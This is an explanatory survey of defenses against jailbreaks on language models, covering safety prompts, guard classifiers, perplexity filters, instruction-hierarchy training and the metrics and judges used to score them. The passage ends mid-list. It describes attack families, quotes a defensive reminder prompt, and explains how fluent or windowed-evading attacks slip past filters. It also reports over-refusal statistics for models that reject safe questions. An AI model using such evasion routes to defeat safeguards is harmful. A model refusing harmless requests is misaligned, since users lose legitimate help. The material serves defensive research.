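# Safety prompts, guard classifiers and safety fine-tuning as defenses against jailbreaks

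## What are the three kinds of defense, and how is their success measured?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model that has learned from a large part of the written internet can explain how to bake bread, but it can also write a convincing scam, so developers train their models to turn down some requests with an answer called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content that its safety rules forbid.

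Defenders have three main tools against jailbreaks. A safety prompt is a set of instructions or examples, added to the model's input, that tell it to refuse harmful requests. A guard classifier is a separate model that checks the user's input or the assistant's output and blocks what it labels unsafe. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further to refuse harmful requests, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who can edit the prompt can add a safety prompt, and anyone who controls the traffic to and from the model can add a guard, but fine-tuning requires access to the weights.

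### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a company's chat assistant to write an email that would trick people into giving up their passwords. The company has already written a system prompt, which is text it puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set the assistant's role and limits.

The request first reaches the input filter, if the company runs one. This filter may include a guard classifier or a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns very low probability. If the filter blocks the request, the user gets a stock refusal and the main model never runs.

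If the filter lets the request through, the software combines it with the system prompt and passes both to the model as one text. A safety prompt takes effect at this point, as part of that text, and can conflict with what the user wrote. Safety fine-tuning also takes effect here, although it was done long before. It changed the model's weights so that the model is likely to refuse a harmful request even without an instruction to do so.

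The model then writes either a refusal or the email. An output filter, again usually a guard classifier, checks that answer and either delivers it or replaces it with a stock refusal.

Few systems use every part of this chain, and researchers divide it up differently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) groups system prompts with training as "model-level" defenses and classes filters as "system-level" ones. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, classifies defenses by the stage at which they act, so prompts and training fall into separate classes. A prompted guard is a hybrid of prompt and filter, in which a general language model is instructed to act as a filter without being trained for the job.

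### The main families of attack

Most published jailbreaks belong to one of five families.

- Hand-written role play: a person invents a character or a scene in which the forbidden answer seems to belong.
- Optimized suffixes: a program searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes a compliant answer more likely when it follows the request.
- Rewriting by another model: a second language model rephrases the request, in many versions reading the target's reply and trying again.
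- Encodings and foreign languages: the attacker puts the request into a cipher, or into a language such as Zulu in which safety training is thin.
- Multi-turn conversations: the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden content over several exchanges.

The families differ a good deal in what they require of the attacker. The best-known suffix method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), is a white-box attack, which means the attacker needs the model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to find one suffix of about 20 tokens. Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the standard example of rewriting by another model, is a black-box attack, so the attacker only needs to send messages and read replies. In the *JailbreakBench* tests on four models (Chao, Debenedetti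 and colleagues, 2024), PAIR used between 30 and 88 queries per request on average.

### From single attacks to rates

The basic measure is the attack success rate: the share of attack attempts that produce a harmful answer, as decided by a judge. The judge may be a person but is nearly always a program. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, slightly simplified, a judge *c* looks at the model's answer to attack *x*ᵢ and at the forbidden behavior *y*, and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Over *N* attacks,

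ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(answer to *x*ᵢ, *y*).

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025; a different survey with the same short title, which stands for "systematization of knowledge") counts an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the judge finds the answer harmful. It also reports the pass rate, which is the share of attacks that get past the guard, regardless of how the model responds. The two rates can differ widely. If a guard lets through 25 of 100 attacks, and the model refuses 15 of those and gives harmful answers to the other 10, the pass rate is 25% and the attack success rate is 10%. The pass rate measures the guard alone, while the success rate measures the guard and the model together, so a mediocre guard can have an excellent success rate if the model behind it is well trained.

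Papers report the effect of a defense using three figures with similar names. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed against the undefended model and 10 succeed against the defended one. The defended attack success rate is 10%, the drop is 30 percentage points, and the defense has blocked 75% of the attacks that used to succeed, since (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75. Xu and colleagues call the last figure the "defense success rate", and a reader who takes it to mean that 25% of all attacks still succeed will overestimate the actual 10% by a factor of 2.5. Their symbol ΔASR is the gap between the success rate a judge reports and the one human labelers find, not the 30-point drop. The relative figure also doesn't show the starting rate, since a fall from 80% to 20% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both 75% reductions.

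A defense that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so any serious comparison must also measure over-refusal, the refusal or blocking of harmless requests. For a guard, the over-refusal rate is its false positive rate on harmless inputs. For a model, the rate depends on what counts as a refusal, because a model can refuse and then answer anyway. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) separates full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, which is any mixture of the two. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions in *XSTest* and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate is either 38% or about 60%, depending on whether partial refusals count.

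### The standard test sets

Most of the numbers in this field come from five collections of requests, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. AdvBench, released in 2023 alongside GCG, is an early list of short harmful requests. HarmBench is broader, and its 510 harmful behaviors include copyright violations and requests tied to a supplied document or an image. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, which allows a quick check for over-refusal. Chao and colleagues built it partly because, they write, many existing sets contain duplicates or requests that no model could fulfill.

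The other two mainly test over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) has 80,000 safe prompts that a language model wrote by softening harmful ones, plus 600 toxic prompts to catch models that accept everything. Cui and colleagues thought XSTest had become too easy, since Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe questions properly. Their own hard subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had rejected, so a high refusal rate on it does not mean that ordinary users meet refusals that often.

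### How judges go wrong

The oldest automated judge is a string match, which counts an attack as successful if the answer does not contain a stock phrase of refusal. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a case where this fails. A model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent instead warned parents about the danger, but the string match recorded a jailbreak because the warning did not open with a stock phrase. The length of the answer also matters for such judges. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model may generate could change the reported success rate by up to 30%.

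Most researchers now use a language model as the judge, either one trained to classify answers or a general one with grading instructions. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompt-answer pairs, including 100 harmless ones from XSTest.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers called harmful | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
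| String match | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard (trained classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier (trained) | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (trained classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B with instructions | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These error rates do not carry over to other material. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran the same HarmBench classifier on 596 human-labeled answers from HarmBench's own validation set, where it agreed with the human labels 90% of the time. It caught 97% of the harmful answers, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small general models with grading instructions were usually right when they called an answer harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions, so their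 wording may explain some of the misses.

Davis and colleagues found an even wider spread. When they ran one suffix attack against one target and changed only the judge model, the reported success rate ranged from 6% to 88%. The attack used the judge during its search, so changing the judge changed the attack as well as the scoring. The judges were also small, at 8 to 12 billion parameters. Larger judges have a better record but still make errors. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4-based scoring by hand and found that it overestimated attack success by 27% on average.

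*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the most pessimistic audit. It collected 6,642 human labels on answers that four models gave under attack, and found that the accuracy of four trained judges often fell close to chance. This is less damning than it sounds because people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. But reported success rates are based on flagged answers, and by the paper's counts people found only 1,437 of them, or 22%, harmful (the text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers).

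Judges make mistakes partly because they react to surface features. Xu and colleagues trace many errors to agreeable opening words, which judges misclassify as compliance, and to fictional framing, which leads judges to miss real harm. Some attacks make false successes more likely by trying thousands of variants of a request and keeping whichever answer the judge scores as most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless answers is 63%, assuming the errors are independent.

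False alarms also limit how low a defense's reported attack success rate can go. Suppose a defended system gives harmless answers to all 100 attacks, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers. The reported attack success rate is then 10%, and no better defense can lower it. The real limit is probably lower, since the harmless items in the JailbreakBench comparison were chosen because they resemble harmful ones. Still, a gap of a few percentage points between two strong defenses may be just judge error. Gao recommends checking the judge on a human-labeled sample and multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. This corrects for false alarms but not for missed harm.

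### Why zero does not mean zero

Even with a perfect judge, a small sample leaves the true success rate uncertain. Suppose that 50 attacks on a defended system all fail. If the true success rate were 6%, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out true rates above roughly 6% but not lower ones. When no attacks succeed, the upper limit on the true rate is approximately three divided by the number of attacks, which is 3% after 100 attacks and 1% after 300.

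Rates above zero are uncertain too. Ten successes in 100 attacks are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. In one of Gao's experiments, 21 successes in 30 attempts gave a rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 86%. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so it is hard to tell whether defenses that score 3% and 7% on a single pass really differ.

### Static and adaptive attacks

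These calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defense being tested, and is typically a file of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack changes, often over many attempts, to beat the particular defense it faces. Nasr and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores the system's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to make the next batch. The attacker can be a person, a search algorithm, or a model trained by reinforcement learning on the scores.

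A good deal of published testing falls between the two. Researchers often run a standard optimizer such as GCG against a new defense without adjusting the optimizer to how the defense works. Nasr and colleagues do not count that as adaptive, even though the optimizer runs a new search each time. Another common shortcut is the transfer attack, in which the tester finds jailbreaks that work on the undefended model and replays them against the defended one. Chao and colleagues tested defenses this way but warn that it gives only a lower bound on the success rate of the worst attack.

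Adaptive testing follows an old rule of computer security, to assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has the resources to keep attacking it. Many people who try a jailbreak have simply copied it from a website, and a static test estimates fairly well how a system will fare against them. But it doesn't show how the system will fare against an attacker who studies the defense first. The 6% limit from 50 failed attempts doesn't show this either, because it covers only further attacks of the same kind.

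## How does a safety prompt work?

A language model chooses each new token according to probabilities that depend on all the text before it. If *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *y*₁, *y*₂, … the tokens of the answer, then the probability of the whole answer *y* is a product over its tokens:

P(*y* | *s*, *u*) = Π P(*y*ᵢ | *s*, *u*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

A safety prompt adds text to *s*, or sometimes around *u*. It succeeds if it makes the model likely to refuse harmful messages but not harmless ones. Researchers published the basic designs in 2023 and 2024 and tested them on models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna (a chat model with little safety training). The test scores help explain the designs but are a poor guide to how current models would do.

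### Four hand-written designs

The simplest design, Self-Reminder, puts the user's message between two reminders. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) began the first reminder with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and then asked for a responsible answer. The second reminder repeated the quoted sentence with "Remember" in front of it.

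Xie and colleagues got the idea from jailbreaks. Of the 58 in their test set, 57 asked ChatGPT to play a character who is free of the usual rules. They reasoned that if a user's text can put the model into a role, the developer's text can put it into a responsible role first. They placed one reminder before the user's text and another after it. On ChatGPT, either reminder alone protected less well than both together, and the opening one helped more than the closing one. Using both cut the attack success rate from 67% to 19% on ChatGPT, but only from 87% to 70% on Vicuna. Xie and colleagues think the effect was probably smaller on Vicuna because a reminder helps only if the model has already learned the relevant values.

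A safety reminder doesn't tell the model what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue that this conflict is a main reason jailbreaks succeed. Their prompt tells the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with a helpful answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Each example answer starts with brief "internal thoughts" on whether the request violates this priority, before the final response. The model copies this format, so if it were asked for the password-stealing email from the earlier example, it would first write that the email would help a thief and then refuse. Developers can hide the thoughts from users.

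Goal prioritization relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which attackers also exploit. In the Vicuna family, larger models were easier to jailbreak without a defense, but the prompt protected them more. It cut the attack success rate from 58% to 35% on the smallest version and from 68% to 19% on the largest.

In-context defense drops the instruction and keeps only examples. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) places one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. The examples can be about a different topic from the user's request. The method uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Attackers can use this ability too, and the same paper describes a jailbreak built from examples of harmful answers.

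Wei and colleagues offer a small theory of why so few examples are enough. They treat the model's answers as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe distribution, with weight 1 − λ. Each refusal in the context is evidence for the safe distribution and multiplies the odds in its favor by at least e^Δ, where Δ measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. To bring the expected harm within ε of the safe distribution's level, it is enough to have

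*k* ≥ (1/Δ) × [ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)]

refusals in the prompt. The attacker's formula is the same with λ in place of 1 − λ. Suppose that λ is 0.01, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.05. The defender then needs two examples and the attacker needs five, so a model that is already fairly safe is easier to push toward safety than away from it.

The theorem covers an easy case, though. It assumes that the context changes only the mix of the two distributions, not the distributions themselves, and it applies to a harmful request without a jailbreak, which is context written to change how the model answers.

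The fourth design, intention analysis, is meant to remove that context. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, argue that role play and invented scenes draw the model's attention away from the harmful question inside them. Their method runs the model twice. The first instruction asks the model to state the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and law, and specifies the opening words of the reply to keep the model on task. The stated intention stays in the conversation, and the second instruction asks for a final answer that follows the safety policy. They didn't spell out the policy because doing so made each query more expensive and helped little.

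Intention analysis cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves readable jailbreaks, from nearly 100% to about 10% or less on the two Vicuna models tested. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) later tested it on Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and found it weak against AutoDAN and against GPTFuzz, which generates new jailbreaks from hand-written ones. In the failures the paper prints, text inside the attack overrode the instruction to analyze it. That test used a shortened version that asks for the analysis and the answer in one pass, so the original two-step version might have done better.

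### Prompts found by search

People wrote these four prompts by hand, and small changes in wording can greatly change how well a prompt works. In one comparison, Llama 2's official safety prompt cut the share of harmful questions that an early Mistral model answered from 65% to 20%, while a shortened version cut it only to 55%. A program can also search for better wording. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 repeatedly revise a reminder based on how the reminder performed against a separate set of jailbreaks, and the revised version worked better than the original.

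Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) gives up on readable wording altogether. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, search for a string of 20 tokens, placed after the user's message, that makes the model refuse even under the worst attack available. They define two losses for an attacked request *x̃* followed by the defensive suffix *p*:

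L_adv = −log P(harmful answer | *x̃*, *p*)

L_safe = −log P(refusal | *x̃*, *p*)

The attacker picks the jailbreak that makes L_adv smallest, and the defender picks the suffix that makes L_safe smallest against that jailbreak. In symbols, where *A* ranges over the available jailbreaks and *x* is the plain request, the defender solves

min over *p* of L_safe(*A*\*(*x*), *p*), where *A*\* = argmin over *A* of L_adv(*A*(*x*), *p*).

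Researchers call this a min-max problem because the defender minimizes its worst-case loss. The formula shows two minimizations only because each side has its own loss to minimize.

1. Start with some string of 20 tokens and attach it to 25 harmful requests from AdvBench.
2. Every 50 steps, run PAIR and GCG again with the current suffix in place, add the hand-written jailbreaks, and keep the attack with the lowest L_adv.
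3. For each position in the suffix, use the model's gradients to list the 256 replacement tokens that promise the largest drop in L_safe.
4. Draw 64 replacements at random from these lists, compute the true L_safe for each, and keep the best.
5. Stop after 500 steps.

Steps 3 and 4 are essentially the GCG attack in reverse. Zhou and colleagues found that finding a defensive suffix takes only about an eighth as much computation as finding an attacking one, and they attribute this to the model's existing tendency to refuse. That tendency may also explain why a suffix they found on Llama 2 worked on GPT-4, where it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6%. When the user's request is short, the model sometimes mentions the suffix in its answer.

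The guarantees in the Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) paper are weaker than its name suggests. The basic guarantee covers only the requests and attacks used in the search for the defensive suffix, and it shows only that adding the suffix does not make the model less safe against them. For unknown attacks, the printed bound rises with the probability that the new attacker is stronger, which contradicts the paper's correct statement that protection may fall in that case. Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO with adaptive attacks.

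### What a prompt changes inside the model

A safety prompt could reduce harmful answers by helping the model recognize harmful requests, or by making it more likely to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish these two effects in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that share a verb, such as capturing a person and capturing a moment with a camera, and gave them to eight open models with and without each of three safety prompts. For each input, they recorded the hidden state at the last token, a long list of numbers from which the model computes the first token of its answer. They reduced the hidden states to two dimensions and plotted them.

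Even without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions formed two groups that a straight line could largely separate. Adding a prompt moved both groups in roughly the same direction, toward the region where the models tend to refuse, without noticeably widening the gap between them. Llama 2 already answered none of the harmful questions, so the official prompt brought no benefit on this test, and it raised refusals of harmless questions from 4% to 21%. By this account, a safety prompt mostly makes a model more likely to refuse questions of both kinds and does little to help it distinguish between them.

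Zheng and colleagues used this finding to build a better prompt. A model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it does anything else. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), starts from the embeddings of an ordinary safety prompt and adjusts the numbers directly while the model's weights stay fixed. It first fits a function *f* that estimates from a hidden state how likely the model is to refuse. Let *d* be the change in *f* that the adjusted prompt causes compared with the original one, and let *l* be 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one. The main part of the loss is

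L = −*l* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *l*) log(1 − σ(*d*)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Making L small pushes *d* up for harmful questions and down for harmless ones, so the two groups move in opposite directions. A second term preserves the separation between the groups, and a third limits other changes to the hidden state, without which the quality of ordinary answers drops sharply.

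With only 200 training questions, DRO cut the average rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 10.3% with the written prompt to 1.4%, and refusals of new harmless questions from 7.1% to 2.0%. When Zheng and colleagues removed the refusal term and trained the prompt only to keep the groups apart, the rate of harmful answers was still 10.0%. This supports their view that these models could recognize harm but did not refuse readily enough. In 18 of 24 cases, the tokens closest to the adjusted embeddings were exactly the original prompt, so the improvement came from shifts too small to express by choosing different words. DRO needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary interface does not have.

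These models had 7 billion parameters, and the questions were plain. The closest recent check is *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026), a study of diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of an answer at once instead of writing from left to right. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect harm from the hidden states of the prompt. With this classifier in front of LLaDA-8B, only about 1% of plainly harmful requests succeeded, and under 2% of those rewritten by PAIR. But the success rate was 23% when the attack nested the request in a harmless-looking task, and 63% when it mixed the request with blank positions for the model to fill in.

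Models already seem to recognize harm in plain requests and in many rewritten ones, but not in all disguised ones. This leaves a use for intention analysis, which targets the disguised requests that Zheng and colleagues' questions left out.

Hazimeh and colleagues also measured how two safety prompts affect harmless requests. On XSTest's safe questions, LLaDA-8B's refusal rate rose from 12% to 21% with Self-Reminder and to 28% with RPO. Its refusal rate stayed below 1% on tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the extra refusals fell on harmless questions that look dangerous. On another model, Dream-7B, RPO doubled the XSTest refusal rate to 58%, but Self-Reminder barely changed it. The paper did not track how the prompts move hidden states, so its results are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' account but do not directly test it.

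### One text for the rule and the attack

All these designs share a structural weakness. The model receives the safety prompt and the user's message as one text and has to determine which part to follow. Special markers show where each message begins, but they affect the model's behavior only because it was trained to respond to them.

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model to a computer that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Operating systems solved this problem with levels of privilege, and databases solved a similar one by never treating user input as a command. A language model has no such barrier. A developer can write in the safety prompt that it outranks the user, but that statement is only text, and an attacker can write a similar one.

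IHEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests how models handle conflicts between instructions from system messages, users, earlier conversation and software tools. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), models did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had more success with goal prioritization, which also states a ranking, but they ranked two goals rather than the sources of instructions and showed the model how to apply the ranking in a pair of examples.

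The early tests of Self-Reminder already showed a sign of the problem. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks could get ChatGPT to reveal email addresses. The reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 63% to 21%. When the user's text also included a forged reply in which ChatGPT seemed to accept its new role, the reminder only cut the rate from 93% to 80%, apparently because the model gave weight to the forged reply.

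A safety prompt can ask the model to think about a request before answering, which gives it another chance to notice the harm. But the model is still reading the same hostile text. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such defenses depend on the model's interpretation of the request, which is what the attack tries to manipulate.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

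The main way to address this weakness is to train the model to give some instructions priority over others. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this instruction hierarchy from ordinary instruction following, which is about whether a model does what an instruction requires. The hierarchy determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. The system prompt usually ranks above the user's instructions, which rank above the output of tools, such as a web page the model has fetched. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak in these terms, as a user's attempt to override a higher-ranked instruction to be safe.

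In earlier related work, Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful requests that each appeared twice, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer. If every example had put safety first, the model could have learned to refuse regardless of the instruction. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate was 6.6%, compared with 20.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. However, the method also teaches the model to answer harmful requests when the prompt ranks helpfulness first.

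Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to the sources of instructions. They generated artificial conflicts between instructions at three levels of privilege and trained GPT-3.5 to follow the higher-level instruction. They trained it first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a score for each attempt.

The newest large result, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), comes from OpenAI and lists several reasons why a hierarchy is hard to teach. One is that a model told to answer in exactly 50 words may fail because it ranked that rule too low or just because it counts badly. Another is that a model can learn to refuse whenever instructions conflict, which earns a good score but makes the model less useful. The paper's dataset is designed to avoid these problems, and during training a program keeps generating new attacks against the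 current version of the model.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model also became more helpful on general safety tests, so it did not improve simply by refusing more. If the remainder of each score is counted as failures, they fell by about 63%, from 15.9% to 5.9%. This is a large gain, but an attacker who can try many times still has openings. The 16 tests also cover more than jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues are equally concerned with attempts to extract a secret system prompt and with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else.

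Other researchers are changing the form of the hierarchy. One approach adds a learned signal to every token to mark whether it came from the system, the user or a data source, so the model doesn't have to rely only on a marker at the start of each message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five levels instead of three and penalizes a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level. More levels may still not be enough for agents that take instructions from many sources, because developers fix the list of roles during training.

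A safety prompt is still useful when a model has been trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. The training teaches the model which instructions take priority, but someone still has to write them, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists safety policies in system messages among the instructions that a model must weigh. The training makes the model give those policies more weight than ordinary text, but it doesn't enforce them as strictly as an operating system enforces privileges. The model's deference to the system prompt is a learned tendency, and an unusual enough input may fail to trigger it.

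## How do perplexity filters and guard classifiers work?

A filter runs outside the main model, so its decision does not depend on which instructions that model follows. The filter returns a score or a label for each text it receives, and the software blocks the text if the result crosses a threshold the developer has set. A perplexity filter scores only how improbable the text is, while a guard classifier tries to judge whether the content is harmful.

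### Scoring text by its improbability

Perplexity condenses the probabilities of all the tokens in a text into one number. In the standard formula, as the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives it, a text *W* with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ has the perplexity

PPL(*W*) = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁)).

Suppose a request has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.1. The negative logarithm of 0.1 is about 2.30, so the mean is also 2.30 and the perplexity is exp(2.30), or about 10. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. If an attacker adds a gibberish suffix of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001 and a negative logarithm of 9.21, the mean over all 40 tokens rises to 5.76 and the perplexity to about 316.

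Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) turned this into a defense in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Their filter lets a prompt through if the logarithm of its perplexity is below a threshold *T*. With *T* set to 4, the plain request in the example passes at 2.30 and the version with the suffix fails at 5.76.

An average over the whole prompt can hide a short suffix in a long request. If the same 20 gibberish tokens follow 400 ordinary ones, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 14, and the filter lets it through. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores short stretches of the prompt separately. A ten-token window entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, however long the rest of the prompt is.

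The developer also has to choose which model does the scoring. *LatentBreak* (2025) compares detectors that use the defended model itself with one that uses a different model, and notes that some models are worse than others at spotting a local jump in perplexity. Using the defended model can save money. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the filter might then add no computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it reads a prompt.

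The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms the developer will accept. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a ten-token window to look for manipulated answers and set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 5% of the untouched ones. Harmless text can also have high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, and that misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045. A threshold of *T* = 4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 55, so it would block both versions. Computer code, web addresses and mathematics also tend to score high, and a windowed filter is more likely to flag them because a single unusual stretch is enough to exceed the threshold.

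### Why fluent attacks pass

A perplexity filter measures only how predictable text is, so it treats a role-play jailbreak in ordinary English like a harmless short story, which is about as predictable. In Google's tests of prompt injections on Gemini, the filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that writes readable text.

An attacker using a suffix search can add a penalty for high perplexity. Jain and colleagues tried this with several penalty weights. At a weight of 0.1, the attacks almost always got past the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% got past the windowed one. Larger weights made the attack itself ineffective. The windowed filter was therefore a real obstacle to the suffix searches of 2023, because a string that is both fluent and able to jailbreak the model is harder to find than one that only needs to jailbreak it.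 This trade-off doesn't arise for attacks that begin with readable text.

### How Llama Guard labels a conversation

Detecting a fluent attack requires a filter that responds to content. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known filter of this kind. Meta took the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and trained it further on labeled examples of safe and unsafe text, so that it writes a verdict on whether a text is safe instead of replying to it.

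1. The software fills in a template with a task (check the user's message, or check the assistant's answer), a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, and the conversation.
2. Llama Guard reads the whole template and computes probabilities for the next token.
3. It writes "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe" it adds a code for the category that the text violates.

*Enhancing Adversarial Attacks through Chain of Thought* (2024) lists Llama Guard's six original categories as violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A request for a password-stealing email would fall under criminal planning. Llama Guard would classify the request alone if used as an input filter, but it would have more information as an output filter because it would classify the finished email with the request as context.

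Because the categories are part of the input, a developer can change the policy without retraining the guard. The developer of a pharmacy's assistant could remove the category on controlled substances, for example. A developer can also ignore the written label and use the probability of the "unsafe" token as a score, blocking requests that score above a threshold. As with a perplexity filter, lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

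Meta has since released several newer versions. Llama Guard 2, from April 2024, uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 11 categories that follow a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. Llama Guard 3, from July 2024, has 14 categories, including code interpreter abuse, and covers eight languages. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and checks text and images with a single model. The version matters a great deal, as shown by the gap between the original and Llama Guard 2 in the JailbreakBench comparison of judges.

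### Smaller guards and guards that reason

Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as the original Llama Guard. It only scores inputs and doesn't generate text. Its developers trained it to recognize the form of an attack, such as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, rather than harmful requests that are worded bluntly. This makes sense if the main model already refuses blunt requests.

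WildGuard, an open model from 2024, classifies whether a user's request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Researchers can use the refusal label to measure over-refusal, but the label does not block anything.

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a guard to write out its reasoning before it gives a label. The model first learns from examples that include the reasoning, then practices on hard cases, where it learns to prefer reasoning that leads to the right label. Training takes little compute, at most about 30 hours of GPU time. The reasoning adds compute each time the guard runs, since it has to write a passage for every message it checks, while Llama Guard writes a word or two.

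### Nine attacks on one model

The broadest comparison of these designs is the *SoK* by Wang and colleagues, which placed nine guards in front of Llama 3 8B. Four of the guards can check either the input or the output or come with two different instructions, so the study reports 13 set-ups in all. Apart from the perplexity filter and the four guards described above, it includes

- SmoothLLM, which makes several copies of the prompt with random changes to the characters and compares the model's answers;
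- GradSafe and Gradient Cuff, which look for telltale patterns in the gradients of the defended model and so need access to its internals;
- SelfDefend, in which a second language model inspects the request while the main model is already working on it.

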